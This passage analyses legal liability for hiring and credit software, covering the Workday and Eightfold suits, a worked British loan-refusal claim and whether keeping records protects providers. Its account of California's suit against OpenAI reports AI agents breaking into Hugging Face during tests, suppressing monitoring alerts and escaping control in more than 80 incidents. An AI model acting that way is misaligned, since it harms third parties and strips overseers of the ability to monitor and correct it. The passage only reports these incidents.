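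In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. At that stage, a court considers whether the applicants' situations are similar enough to proceed together, not whether the claim is true. Workday denies that its software discriminates. The agency argument lets applicants seek records from the vendor as a defendant. Without it, they would have to collect those records from each employer.

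The plaintiffs suing Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, do not need to prove discrimination. Erin Kistler and another job applicant allege that Eightfold compiles information about candidates and rates them from 0 to 5, which would make its reports "consumer reports" like those of a credit bureau. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to see what Eightfold holds on them and dispute errors, and employers would have to show them the report before rejecting them because of it. The plaintiffs say none of this happened. Eightfold has said it uses only data from candidates and its customers, and denies collecting data from social media.

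California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, not a decision about a person. It is relevant because the state wants to hold a provider responsible for what its agents did in the company's own tests, before any customer was involved. Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

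At $2,500 per violation, any penalty would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. A hundred violations would cost each defendant $250,000, which would be trivial for OpenAI, but the sum could be enormous if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

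### The applicant's claim

In one version of the loan example, the vendor used an outdated credit file and the lender refused the applicant, who lives in Britain. She then borrowed £8,000 from another lender for three years at 15% interest. The first lender would have charged 7%. Her monthly payments are £277 instead of £247, so the refusal cost her about £1,090.

British data protection law requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and it entitles people to compensation for damage when a company breaks that rule.

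| What she has to show | Evidence | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Her data were wrong | Proof that she paid off the card on 20 February, and the credit file dated 16 February in the vendor's record | The file was correct on its date |
| The vendor should have known | A signed receipt showing that the bureau delivered a new file on 8 March | An import failed despite reasonable checks |
| The error caused the refusal | The formula, which gives 605 with the right debts instead of 583, and the lender's threshold of 600 | The officer might have refused her anyway |
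| She lost money | Both lenders' interest rates and her new loan agreement | She could have found a cheaper loan |

She has a fairly strong claim against the vendor. Once she shows a breach and the resulting damage, the vendor is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. If the lender accepted 97 of every 100 applicants who scored between 600 and 610, the officer probably would have accepted her too. The vendor could argue that it only processed data on the lender's instructions, but the lender would then be responsible for the inaccurate data.

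The receipt shows that the bureau was not at fault. If the bureau had sent nothing since 16 February, the defendant would be different, even though her evidence of an error would be the same. The card company might be responsible if it had reported the payment late. British courts have accepted claims against companies that report wrong information. In *Durkin v DSG Retail* (2014), a dispute that began in 1998, the UK Supreme Court held that a bank had been careless in reporting a customer to credit agencies as a defaulter, and upheld £8,000 for the damage to his credit.

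The claim against the host is much weaker. Suppose the applicant complains that the model of 2 March rated her income 2 instead of 3. If the old release gave her prompt a 3 in 80 of 100 runs and the new one did so in only 20, the change probably made the difference. She would have proved causation but not a breach, because the host never promised her a particular rating and a stricter judgement of irregular income is not obviously inaccurate data. The vendor might have a claim if its contract required notice of changes, but the applicant would receive no money under that contract.

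If she alleges sex discrimination and other applicants' results support her, the lender can still try to justify the difference by showing that the formula is a proportionate way to predict repayment. The Equality Act applies mainly to the lender, as the company that offers loans to the public. To hold the vendor liable under the Act, she would probably have to show that it acted as the lender's agent or knowingly helped the lender discriminate.

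Even the strong version of the claim may fail for practical reasons. An expert could easily cost more than £1,090, and on the small claims track the winner usually cannot recover much of this. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about financial companies, is free and does not require her to hire an expert. It can examine what the lender did, but would still need the vendor's records to discover the old credit file.

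### Do good records protect a provider?

Liability can encourage companies to keep evidence or to avoid having any. A careful company has a reason to keep evidence, because it needs records to show that it was careful, as the bureau did with its receipt. Such records can also help it win credit from a prosecutor, recover money from a supplier or settle a weak complaint quickly.

But records can also show that a company knew of a danger and carried on. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites a research report OpenAI had published and the company's own disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another company might read this and advise engineers to investigate less or write less down. New York employers who paid for bias audits and then did not publish them may have reasoned the same way.

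But the state also criticises OpenAI in the complaint for disclosing too little. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Publishing the rest would have given the state more material but removed that accusation.

The burden of proof largely determines which effect is stronger. Suppose 100 people each claim £1,000 from a vendor. A careful vendor is at fault in two cases and a careless one in 30. With full records, the court decides every case correctly. Without them, claimants win five cases if they have to prove fault and all 100 if the law presumes it.

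| | Full records | No records, claimant must prove fault | No records, court presumes fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful vendor pays | £2,000 | £5,000 | £100,000 |
| Careless vendor pays | £30,000 | £5,000 | £100,000 |

The careful vendor is better off with records under either rule. The careless one saves £25,000 by keeping none if claimants must prove fault, but loses £70,000 if the court presumes fault. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of keeping records and the many people who never sue. Still, they suggest why a presumption like the one in the Product Liability Directive can work where an appeal to good practice would not. That directive does not apply to refused loans, so careless companies have more reason to avoid keeping records of them.

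A presumption can be unfair to a small company that lost its records in an ordinary accident, which is one reason to let companies rebut it. It also does nothing to encourage companies to look for problems that no rule requires them to record. Lawmakers can encourage this by limiting how others use what a company finds. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential programme can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI providers could protect a vendor that itself reported the failed import, as long as the rule did not block the applicant's claim for her £1,090.
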